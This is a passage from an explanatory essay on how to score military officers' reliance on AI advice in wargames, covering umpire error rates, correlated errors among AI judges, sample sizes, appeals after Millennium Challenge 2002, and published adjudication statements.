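With an error rate of 8 percent, this comes to 0.104, so the standard deviation over 100 decisions is √10.4, or about 3.2 points. The officer's corrected total would usually fall between about 75 and 87. The standard deviation rises to 5.1 points with 15 percent errors and 11.5 points with 30 percent. When the two error rates add up to 1, the formula divides by zero because the umpire's rulings are no better than chance.

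The correction also does not help with feedback on single decisions. Telling an officer that a choice was worth minus 0.095 points teaches them nothing, and the formula does not show which 5 of the 16 notices of over-reliance were false.

### Where the error rates come from

Repeated rulings give only a minimum for the umpire's error rates, so an instructor who wants the actual rates has to test him on many cases with trusted answers. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the same kind of correction to AI systems that grade other systems' answers. In one of their examples, the judge recognises 90 percent of right answers and 70 percent of wrong ones. Even with unlimited answers to grade, they need about 200 human-checked cases to get the margin of error on the corrected score below 5 points either way.

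An instructor with 200 trusted cases could train officers on those. Measuring the umpire's error rates is worthwhile only if the instructor can reuse them for many officers and new problems, which assumes the umpire errs equally often on all of them.

Suppose two officers each make the right choice 80 percent of the time. One mostly plans daylight attacks, which the umpire misjudges 5 percent of the time. The other mostly plans night attacks, which the umpire misjudges 15 percent of the time. Their raw scores are 77 and 71 percent. If the instructor corrects both scores using the average error rate of 10 percent, they become 84 and 76 percent. The correction widens the gap from 6 points to about 8, even though the officers choose equally well.

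Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a worse case in real data. An AI judge graded two models' answers to biology questions and was much better at telling right from wrong in one model's answers than in the other's. The denominator in the surrogate formula, 1 − *e*₀ − *e*₁, was 0.38 for one model and 0.09 for the other. When Fiedler used one set of error rates for both, the corrected comparison ranked the better model lower, with high confidence. He recommends measuring the error rates separately for each model before trusting such a correction. Scoring officers this way would require a separate set of trusted cases for each style of planning.

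### When the umpire shares the adviser's mistakes

The correction fails completely when the umpire makes the same errors as the AI system. Suppose the system's advice and the umpire's rulings both assume that engineers can build a floating bridge in two hours, when it takes four. The umpire then marks 8 of the 30 wrong pieces of advice as right and rules correctly on everything else, so he still makes 8 errors in 100.

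Two officers take the course, and both have true rates of 90 and 60 percent. One is an engineer who knows how long bridging takes. She overrides all 8 of the bridging errors and 10 of the other 22 pieces of wrong advice. The other is a gunner who accepts all 8 bridging errors but overrides 18 of the other 22.

| | Engineer | Gunner |
|---|---|---|
| Truly right choices | 81 of 100 | 81 of 100 |
| Measured rate for following right advice | 63 of 78 (81%) | 71 of 78 (91%) |
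| Measured rate for overriding wrong advice | 10 of 22 (45%) | 18 of 22 (82%) |
| Choices the umpire marks right | 73 | 89 |
| Surrogate score with the exact error rates | 72 | 94 |

The surrogate formula makes the comparison worse even though the instructor uses the umpire's exact error rates. It assumes that, given whether the advice was right, the umpire's errors are unrelated to what the officer knows or does. Here, the errors coincide with the engineer's best decisions and the gunner's worst.

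Statisticians face the same problem when they compare medical tests using an imperfect reference. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* reports simulations in which such a reference often did little harm to a comparison of two tests' accuracy. The estimated difference between the tests was strongly biased only when one test, like the gunner, tended to make the same errors as the reference and the other did not.

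Asking the umpire to rule again would not reveal the problem, because he would repeat his wrong answer and the disagreement formula would give an error rate of zero. The same happens when a combat model is used to judge an adviser trained on that model.

### Whether a different umpire helps

Taking the umpire from another source is the obvious remedy, though the evidence is discouraging when the umpire is an AI. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers 71 language models gave to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, whereas guessing would have produced a match 33 percent of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

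Kim and colleagues also used some of the models to grade the others. Each judge overrated weaker models, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too, and underrated stronger ones, because it could not recognise right answers to questions it had got wrong itself. So if an AI adviser is better than the AI umpire, officers would lose marks for following some of its best advice.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied newer systems that judged which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three companies, were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time on one test. But the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The researchers convert a panel of *n* judges with an average error correlation ρ into an equivalent number of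 independent ones:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4

By this measure, a unanimous ruling from the three systems provides little more independent information than a ruling from one. The measure does not predict the panel's accuracy.

Changing the type of AI judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of AI judge and found that the two tended to be wrong in the same places. It could not establish whether the cause was similar training, overly literal reading or unwritten conventions.

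Hossain and colleagues had more success when they added five smaller models to six leading ones. This raised the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8, because the two groups made different mistakes. But the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for the panel of three leading systems. An instructor may have to choose between the most accurate panel and the one whose agreement is the strongest evidence that a ruling is correct.

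None of these studies tested human umpires. A retired engineer would probably not share a language model's mistakes about bridges, but a human panel could repeat the adviser's errors if developers trained the adviser on the panel's doctrine. An instructor can test for shared errors by planting the kinds of errors the adviser makes in problems for the umpires, then counting how many the umpires accept.

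### Scoring against a spread of rulings

When umpires disagree, an instructor usually takes the majority's ruling and ignores the minority's. Medical researchers face the same choice with diagnoses. Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) examined AI systems that identify skin conditions from photographs in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*. Dermatologists supplied the answer key by each listing the conditions they thought possible. In one case, the lists from six dermatologists included both melanoma, a dangerous cancer, and haemangioma, which is usually harmless, and no diagnosis clearly had the most support.

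Stutz and colleagues use a statistical model to turn such lists into many plausible answer keys instead of one, each consistent with what the experts said. They score the AI system against every key and average the results. In the melanoma case, one system's three suggestions included the top diagnosis in 70 percent of the plausible keys, and another's included it in all of them. At least a quarter of the cases in the dataset had significant uncertainty of this kind. Scoring against a single key typically overstated the systems' accuracy, and a system's accuracy could differ by up to 4 percentage points between the most and least favourable keys.

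The same approach would work for the river crossing. Suppose the AI system recommends crossing at dawn, and five umpires separately rule on whether dawn or dusk is better. The instructor can treat the five as a sample from a large pool of similar umpires and calculate the probability that most of the pool would favour dawn. The figures below assume that every possible split in the pool was equally likely before anyone ruled.

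| Umpires for dawn | Score for following the advice | Score for overriding it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.66 | 0.34 |

If one umpire changes his mind and turns a 3–2 vote into 2–3, an officer scored by majority vote drops from full marks to zero. Under this method, her score drops from 0.66 to 0.34. Contested cases therefore count for less, and she can see which of her decisions the umpires found difficult.

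The result depends on how much the instructor trusts the umpires. Stutz and colleagues found no objective way to set that level of trust, so they report scores for a range of levels, and an instructor could do the same. Votes also don't show how close the choice was. Five umpires who each think dawn is slightly better than dusk will vote 5–0, and so will five who think dusk would be a disaster. It would help to ask the umpires for odds as well.

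Using a spread of rulings does not protect against a mistake that all the umpires share. If all five are wrong about the bridge, an officer receives 0.98 points for following bad advice. Stutz and colleagues acknowledge that even an unlimited number of experts might not lead to the right answer.

### How many decisions it takes to tell two officers apart

Even with perfect rulings, an instructor needs many decisions to rank officers fairly. Suppose one truly overrides 60 percent of wrong advice and another 80 percent. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, the number of pieces of wrong advice each officer has to see is roughly

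7.84 × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.6)² ≈ 78

If 30 percent of the advice is wrong, that means about 260 decisions for each officer. Wrong rulings raise this number because they shrink the measured gap. The table assumes that both officers follow 90 percent of correct advice and that the umpire makes errors at random.

| Wrong rulings | Decisions per officer, 60% against 80% | Decisions per officer, 50% against 90% |
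|---|---|---|
| None | 260 | 55 |
| 8 percent | 400 | 90 |
| 15 percent | 530 | 125 |

The Schemmer approach, like the one in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), needs even more decisions because it drops cases where the officer and the AI initially agree. Of the 20 river crossings in the first example, only 3 counted towards the officer's relative self-reliance. At that rate, distinguishing a relative self-reliance of 60 percent from one of 80 percent would take about 520 decisions from each officer, even with perfect rulings.

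Wargames produce far fewer decisions. Epstein's exercise had 42 actions per game, or six decisions for each role. If all six came with AI advice, an instructor whose umpire errs 8 percent of the time would need about 67 games to separate the 60 percent officer from the 80 percent one. Separating a 50 percent officer from a 90 percent one would still take 15 games.

After a single game, an officer's rate for overriding wrong advice would be based on about two rulings. Epstein's results show how easily such a figure can change. One of the exercise's published findings depended on 15 rulings across nine games, and the count behind it changed every time he ran one of his AI umpires again. Another depended on 190 rulings, and it changed in only one game across all the repeat runs.

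Short computer games give players advice more often. In the naval game with two AI advisers, a player received up to 14 recommendations in seven minutes, so 400 would take less than three and a half hours. But they would all concern the same few choices about the same few aircraft. Laboratory experiments fall in between. Participants in *Adjust for Trust* (2025) faced sequences of 30 problems, and an adviser that was right 71 percent of the time would have given each of them about 9 pieces of wrong advice. That number is useful when researchers average over many people, but it is too small to rank two of them.

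An instructor could likewise score a whole class to see whether training improved its reliance on AI advice. If thirty officers each work on the same 12 problems, they make 360 decisions, but the results depend on only 12 rulings, about four of which concern wrong advice. One mistaken ruling would make 30 marks wrong. Hossain and colleagues measured a related effect when they treated ten judges' votes on the same 100 items as 1,000 separate observations. In up to 28 percent of their comparisons, this produced a statistically significant difference that disappeared when they counted each item once. The class result would be more trustworthy if the instructor spread the 360 decisions over many more problems, each with its own ruling.

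## Disputed rulings, and scores that depend less on them

Officers do not always accept their marks. When the umpire rules that an officer's crossing failed, she can reconsider how she used the AI system's advice or decide, sometimes correctly, that the game is wrong. If the umpire errs in 8 percent of his rulings, about 5 of the 16 notices that she relied too much on the system are false.

### What trainees do with a bad result

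In *Assessment Strategies for Educational Wargames*, Kuehn (2021) studied how an American military college for mid-career officers assesses its games. She interviewed four faculty members, read their teaching documents and observed a faculty day on wargaming. The faculty described two habits that get in the way of learning. Some students "fight the game", blaming a flaw in it when their team loses more troops than expected, and in the worst cases dismissing every lesson from it. Others "game the game", looking for ways to collect points under the rules instead of thinking about the military problem.

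The second habit could produce an excellent reliance score. An officer who notices that the combat model gives too little weight to surprise can override every recommendation to attack by surprise. Each override will look correct in the game's results, and the instructor will think she has learned when to doubt the AI system.

The faculty also warned that winning can persuade students that there was one right answer, when the right decision depends on the context. A reliance score makes this worse, because it labels each choice right or wrong. Kuehn's study covers one college, and she did not interview students, so it can't show how common these habits are or how often the students who blamed the game had good reason to.

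Research on feedback suggests that the problem also occurs outside wargames. In a 1996 review of several hundred comparisons, the psychologists Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi found that feedback improved performance on average but made it worse in more than a third of cases. They say that people who learn from feedback that they are falling short of a standard can try harder, lower the standard, give up on it or reject the feedback. They also argue that feedback works less well when it draws attention to the person rather than the task, as "You trust AI too much" does. If an officer hears instead that "The system used yesterday's water level, and the overnight report gave a new one", she can confirm it for herself and knows what to check next time.

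### Millennium Challenge 2002

The most famous dispute over a wargame's rulings arose from Millennium Challenge 2002, which U.S. Joint Forces Command held in July and August 2002 to assess a concept called Rapid Decisive Operations. The command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* describes the event as the largest joint experiment the United States had ever conducted. It involved more than 13,500 personnel at 25 locations and combined live and simulated forces in an imaginary war set in 2007.

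Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, played the commander of the opposing Red forces. He set out his objections in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), which the Pentagon declassified in 2024. Blue, the American side, had sent Red an ultimatum and moved warships into the Gulf. After watching a second group of amphibious ships pass through the straits early on 27 July, Van Riper decided to strike first with a combined attack by aircraft, boats and missiles.

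The controllers, who acted as umpires, ruled that Red had destroyed four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience in surface warfare judged from the simulation's results that the losses in the same attack included major warships and four amphibious ships. Van Riper writes that the controllers "re-engineered" their figure, starting from the smallest fleet Blue needed to continue the exercise.

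A later check found that the simulation had also been unfair to Blue. Because of a fault in the way the models were linked, one type of Blue missile could not shoot down missiles launched from aircraft. When the naval officer removed every hit by an air-launched missile from his count, the losses fell by one ship, the cruiser *Antietam*. The fault therefore explained very little of the gap between his count and the controllers' ruling.

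From 29 July the exercise director bypassed Van Riper and gave instructions to his chief of staff. The controllers had Red switch on its air-defence radars so that Blue could destroy them. When Blue could not gather enough troops to attack four disputed islands, the controllers told Red to script a surrender on two of them. Blue could not find Red's commander either, so the controllers scripted his location, and he died on 9 August as scheduled.

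The controllers had practical reasons for their rulings, because live troops had fixed dates for their landings and parachute drops, and the simulated war had to match. Sinking much of the fleet in the first days would have left thousands of people with nothing to practise. But a game run under those rulings could not test whether the concept worked. According to Task & Purpose's *The lost lesson of Millennium Challenge 2002*, the command acknowledged in its own review that it had constrained free play to deliver a Blue win. *Six Rules for Wargaming* (Anderson and Dilegge, 2015), whose first author was on the Red team, says that teachers of wargaming use the event as an example of how not to design or run a game.

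If Blue's commander had used an AI adviser, nobody could have used these rulings to score how well he relied on it. Advice to keep the second group of amphibious ships out of the Gulf would have looked prudent by the naval officer's count but overcautious by the controllers' count. Advice to attack all four islands would have looked sound because the controllers made two of the garrisons surrender.

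Van Riper's report is a better model of an appeal than anything Kuehn's faculty describe, although he had lost the argument, had reasons to complain and calls his own assessments subjective. He compares rulings with the simulation's output, quotes the controllers' messages with their dates and times, and includes the fault that had helped his own side. He also grades most of his objections by how much they matter. He writes, for example, that the one-sided news broadcasts would have only a minor influence on the assessment and the scripting a very significant one. Students who say the game was rigged may be as right as he was, but without a similar record their instructor can't tell whether they have a valid objection or are making excuses.

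### When a promotion depends on the score

Officers have more reason to dispute a ruling when it affects their careers, and the Pentagon is introducing an evaluation that may use wargames. In a memo of 20 May 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the armed services to develop a measure of "joint warfighting ability" for promotions. Stars and Stripes (2026) reported that a spokesperson promised "objective, data-driven" standards and said no new metrics were available.

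A second memo, dated 28 May, set up a team to design a "Joint Warfighting Evaluation" for colonels and Navy captains who are candidates for their first star. Task & Purpose reports that the evaluation will assess "operational analysis, communications, and decision-making skills". According to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon adds new 'warfighter' evaluation for officers seeking first star*, Hegseth announced it on 22 September under a slightly different name, the "Joint Warfighter Evaluation". Each service will use its own format. These include written exams, digital wargames, interactive simulations and AI-enabled evaluations, according to a summary of a report in The Hill by Davis (2026), in *Pentagon Adds Battlefield Test to General Officer Promotions*.

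Very little about the scoring is public. The published accounts name the skills and the formats, but they give no marking scheme or pass mark, do not explain who or what will judge a wargame's results, and do not mention a right of appeal. Fifteen members of Congress asked for more information in a letter of 27 July, published by the Office of Rep. Cisneros (2026). In seven questions, they asked who designs the evaluation, under what authority and who approves it, but not how an officer could challenge a result.

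Nothing published suggests that the evaluation will score how officers use AI advice, and "AI-enabled" may only mean that an AI system helps with the marking. But if a service bases part of the result on a digital wargame, it will face all the problems of scoring by outcome, with fewer decisions per officer than a long course provides. Using different formats also makes some results harder to check, because a captain who loses a simulated battle may have no equivalent of the answer key that a colonel can consult after failing a written exam.

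### Appeals

Millennium Challenge is a good argument for letting players challenge rulings. The second look at the fleet battle exposed an invented loss figure and a fault in the simulation, which would have been missed if everyone had accepted the first result. Appeals may also make officers more willing to learn from their marks. Kuehn notes that students who don't think they have a fair chance may lose motivation and become less receptive to feedback.

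The case against appeals is that officers challenge only the rulings that hurt them. The officer who makes 81 right choices in 100 gets credit for 76 because the umpire errs 8 percent of the time. He marks 24 of her choices wrong, and between 6 and 7 of those marks are mistaken. She appeals all 24. The panel reverses 80 percent of the mistaken marks, but because she argues well, it also reverses 20 percent of the correct ones.

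Her appeals gain her about 5 points that she deserved and 3 or 4 that she did not, raising her score to about 85. An equally good officer who never appeals stays at 76, and the 9-point difference comes entirely from their willingness to argue. The appeals reduce the number of wrong marks on the first officer's record from 8 to about 6, but about 5 of those now favour her.

To limit this, the panel should review a random sample of the rulings that favoured trainees, as well as the ones they contest. If it overturns a ruling, it should change the mark of everyone who faced the same problem, including those who did not appeal. It should also require appeals to be written, anonymous and based on a fact in the briefing, a rule or a log entry. The panel can look up whether the umpire used the wrong river depth, for example, but not whether a real enemy would have run.

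If an AI system decides appeals, organisers should test whether its rulings depend on the argument or on the wording. *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (2026) describes such a test for a role-playing game, in which an AI referee decides whether a player's action needs a dice roll or succeeds automatically. The player's intention stays the same while the wording changes, and some versions are written to persuade the referee. The referee fails if the persuasive wording causes a ruling that differs from the human one. A staff college could submit each appeal twice, once in the officer's words and once in a plain summary, and check whether the ruling changes.

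An umpire could also let the officer object before anyone knows the result. Epstein built a version of his exercise in which the umpire shows a player its reasoning and accepts one rebuttal before the die roll. The officer cannot use a rebuttal at that stage to excuse a failure, but she can use it to argue for better odds, so her opponent would need a turn as well. Epstein has not tested this version, because his scripted players could not give rebuttals. He also mentions a rule of thumb among wargamers that players accept a defeat if they understand why they lost, but he could not trace it to a published source and has not tested it.

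### When the umpire is a language model

An officer can appeal a ruling only if she can find out how the umpire reached it. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that language models make this harder. In an open-ended game, the same kind of text determines both what a player attempts and what then happens in the simulated world. Matlin names five ways such games can fail: decision laundering, opaque adjudication, role collapse, escalation caused by the adjudication and a failure of strategic imagination. Matlin concludes that no wargame using language models should inform planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response unless outsiders can audit its safety case, the argument that it is safe. Until then, Matlin would use these games only to stress-test the AI agents that influence decisions.

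The paper is about decisions of state, which are weightier than grading a major's river crossing, but two of the five failures it describes would apply directly to a reliance score. If the adjudication is opaque, the officer can't tell whether she lost marks for her choice or for the system's unstated assumption about bridges. Something like decision laundering would occur if a promotion board treated the mark as a measurement when it was one language model's assessment of another's advice.

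War Room (2026) reports that several seminars at the US Army War College used language models to speed up adjudication in the 2026 academic year, because strict rules and slow rulings had distracted students and instructors from the lesson. NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* describes tests in which language models applied rules, helped players and ran whole factions. If the same model both applied the rules and advised players, it would be judging its own advice.

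*Designing A Generative AI Platform For Tactical Training Of Junior Officers* criticizes conventional digital wargames for opacity too, and a human umpire may not be able to explain a hunch. An AI umpire can at least write down a reason for every ruling, which helps an officer to appeal but doesn't establish that the ruling was sound. Epstein's AI umpires logged their reasoning each time, yet those that ruled freely changed about one outcome in seven when they judged again. An auditor who read only one set of reasons couldn't detect these changes.

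### Grading the reasons and the checks

Since outcomes are so easy to dispute, an instructor could grade how the officer dealt with the advice and ignore what happened to the brigade. At the river this might work as follows:

1. Before she sees the advice, she writes down which crossing she prefers and why.
2. She reads the AI system's recommendation and lists the facts in it that she checked, where she checked them and what she found.
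3. She makes her decision and names one fact that would have changed it.
4. The instructor grades the sheet before the umpire rules on the crossing, so that the result cannot colour the grade.

Suppose the system based its recommendation on yesterday's water level, but an overnight report in the briefing shows the river has risen. An officer who found the discrepancy and allowed for it did her job, whether or not the bridge survived. Her mark depends on that report, which she and the instructor can both read.

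Kuehn's case study suggests that this would suit military colleges. Teams there already fill in a sheet for each turn, and she proposes adapting it to record their reasoning or the risks they see. The exercise rubric she describes also concentrates on process. It covers planning, problem framing, problem solving, risk management and leadership, which an instructor can assess whichever plan a team chooses. Her faculty also raised the problem that a team's decision can hide what its members thought, which a separate sheet for each officer would address.

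But the faculty were not satisfied with their rubrics. Some doubted that the criteria captured what students did, and others found that colleagues had trouble applying them. About a third of the instructors were in their first year of teaching, and they had to run the game and guide the discussion while assessing students.

Grading reasons therefore needs a judge too, and judges of reasons disagree. If two instructors each accept 70 of 100 officers' reasons as adequate and agree on 80 of the sheets, that sounds reliable. But two instructors who each accepted 70 sheets at random would agree on 58 of them on average (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A standard measure called Cohen's kappa compares the agreement above chance with the most that was possible:

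κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

They achieved only about half of the possible agreement beyond chance. Instructors should agree more on a narrow question, such as "Did she compare the water level with the overnight report?", than on "Was her reasoning sound?", which each instructor is likely to judge by their own standard.

Narrow questions are easier to game, though. An officer who learns that checks earn marks may open every document in the briefing and then follow the advice anyway. A time limit would help by making her choose which facts are worth checking. It would also make the exercise more like staff work, where nobody has time to verify everything. A marking scheme based on written reasons would also underrate any experienced officers who see at once that a plan is wrong but struggle to explain why.

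The grade also measures something other than appropriate reliance, since an officer can check every figure and still make a poor choice. Instructors should report checking and the quality of the choice separately. They should also test whether checking helps, which they could do by using fixed-answer problems to see whether officers with high marks for checking catch more of the planted errors.

### Scoring mechanically what can be checked

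Epstein recommends dividing a score into two parts. Software keeps a ledger of everything that fixed rules can settle, a judge handles the rest, and the organisers state how much of the total the judge controls. The river crossing might divide like this:

| Question | Who or what settles it |
|---|---|
| Did the officer open the overnight river report before deciding? | The exercise log |
| Did her order request the bridging engineers in time? | The log and the stated deadline |
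| Did the plan send any vehicle over a bridge too weak for it? | A comparison with the load limits |
| Did she correct the system's figure for the water level? | The answer key |
| Was crossing at dawn better than waiting until dark? | The umpire |

If the first four questions carry 85 points and the last carries 15, replacing the umpire can change an officer's score by at most 15 points. Epstein points out that this limit offers less protection where there is a pass mark or a ranking. For example, one officer earns 71 points from the ledger and 8 from the umpire, totaling 79, while another earns 68 and 12, totaling 80. If a slightly stricter umpire gives the second officer 10 points instead of 12, she drops from first place to second, and she fails if the pass mark is 80.

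An umpire can influence scores more than his share of the points suggests. If nearly every officer scores between 80 and 85 on the ledger, most of the difference between them will come from the 15 points the umpire awards. Organisers should therefore report how much of the variation in scores comes from the umpire. Epstein's reporting standard allows either this figure or the umpire's share of the points, but the variation matters more for a promotion board.

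Organisers who use a ledger are also more likely to give the most marks to whatever is easiest to count. In the table above, only the umpire's question is about which plan was better. Reducing its weight makes the score easier to defend but less informative about the decision a commander would care about. Students trying to game the score would concentrate on the other four questions.

### Leaving disputed rulings out

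An instructor can also exclude cases on which umpires disagree, but each exclusion has to apply to every officer. Suppose an officer has 14 right marks and 6 wrong ones, a score of 70 percent. If her objections get 4 of the wrong marks removed, her score rises to 14 out of 16, or 88 percent, though her decisions were no better. It is safer to have several umpires rule on each problem before the course and to drop, for all officers, any problem on which the umpires disagree.

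Even then, excluding disputed rulings removes the hard cases first. The next example assumes that 60 of 100 decisions are easy and 40 are hard, and that the umpires disagree on 32 of the hard ones.

| | First officer | Second officer |
|---|---|---|
| Right choices on 60 easy cases | 57 | 54 |
| Right choices on 40 hard cases | 20 | 30 |
| All 100 cases | 77% | 84% |
| The 68 undisputed cases | 61 (90%) | 60 (88%) |

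The second officer is much better at the hard decisions, but just 8 of them count when a course scores only undisputed cases. She then drops from 7 points ahead of the first officer to slightly behind. Such a course would reward the first officer for being more careful with routine problems.

It would be more honest to report each officer's result as a range, from her score if every disputed case went against her to her score if every one went in her favour. The first officer's range would be 61 to 93 percent and the second's 60 to 92. These ranges are too wide to rank the two officers, which reflects the umpires' own uncertainty. Instructors can still use the 32 disputed problems in the discussion afterwards, where officers can compare their reasons without anyone having to decide who was right.

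Excluding disputed cases works only when somebody notices the dispute. If all the umpires make the same mistake, they won't disagree, so the case stays in the score.

### Publishing how the rulings were made

Epstein's last remedy is for anyone who uses an AI judge to publish an "adjudication statement" with eight items. The statement wouldn't change the score, but it would help readers judge how far to trust it. A staff college could use the same list for human umpires. The entries in the right-hand column are invented.

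| Item | What a college might write |
|---|---|
| Method | The umpire sets odds for both crossings before the die roll and may not change them |
| Judge | One retired engineer officer; or the AI model, its version, its settings and the software that runs it |
| Marking rules | The full text, and the order in which the judge saw the cases |
| Agreement between judges | A second umpire ruled differently on 15 of 100 cases |
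| The judge's share | 15 of 100 points, and 40 percent of the variation between officers |
| Human audit | Two outside officers rechecked 40 rulings and disagreed with 3 |
| Rulings behind each conclusion | 60 for the class average; 6 for one officer's rate of overriding wrong advice |
| Repeatability | The umpire changed 6 of 100 rulings when he judged them again |

Most of this takes little extra work, because organisers already have the records. Only the repeatability figure necessarily requires extra rulings. The first item alone would have changed how people read Millennium Challenge, since the controllers would have had to disclose that they set Blue's losses at a level that let the exercise continue.

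The number of rulings matters most for individual officers. "She overrode only a third of the bad advice" sounds like a fact about her character, but if the report says "she overrode two of six, according to one umpire", a promotion board can see that a single different ruling could change the figure substantially. Organisers can count the relevant rulings before they choose an umpire. If there are too few, they can add more problems or decide not to report the rate.

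Epstein offers the count as a hypothesis, drawn from only four findings in one exercise. One finding that rested on 15 rulings changed much more than another that rested on 11, so the count is only a rough guide. How close a result is to its threshold and whether the umpire's errors all run in the same direction also matter.

Publishing a statement doesn't improve the rulings either. Epstein completed one for his own study, disclosing that he had not logged the exact versions or settings of his AI judges and that no human had audited their rulings. Readers can see from this which results would be hard to reproduce. An officer whose college published the same admissions would have good grounds for an appeal, but her mark would stand until somebody audited the rulings.
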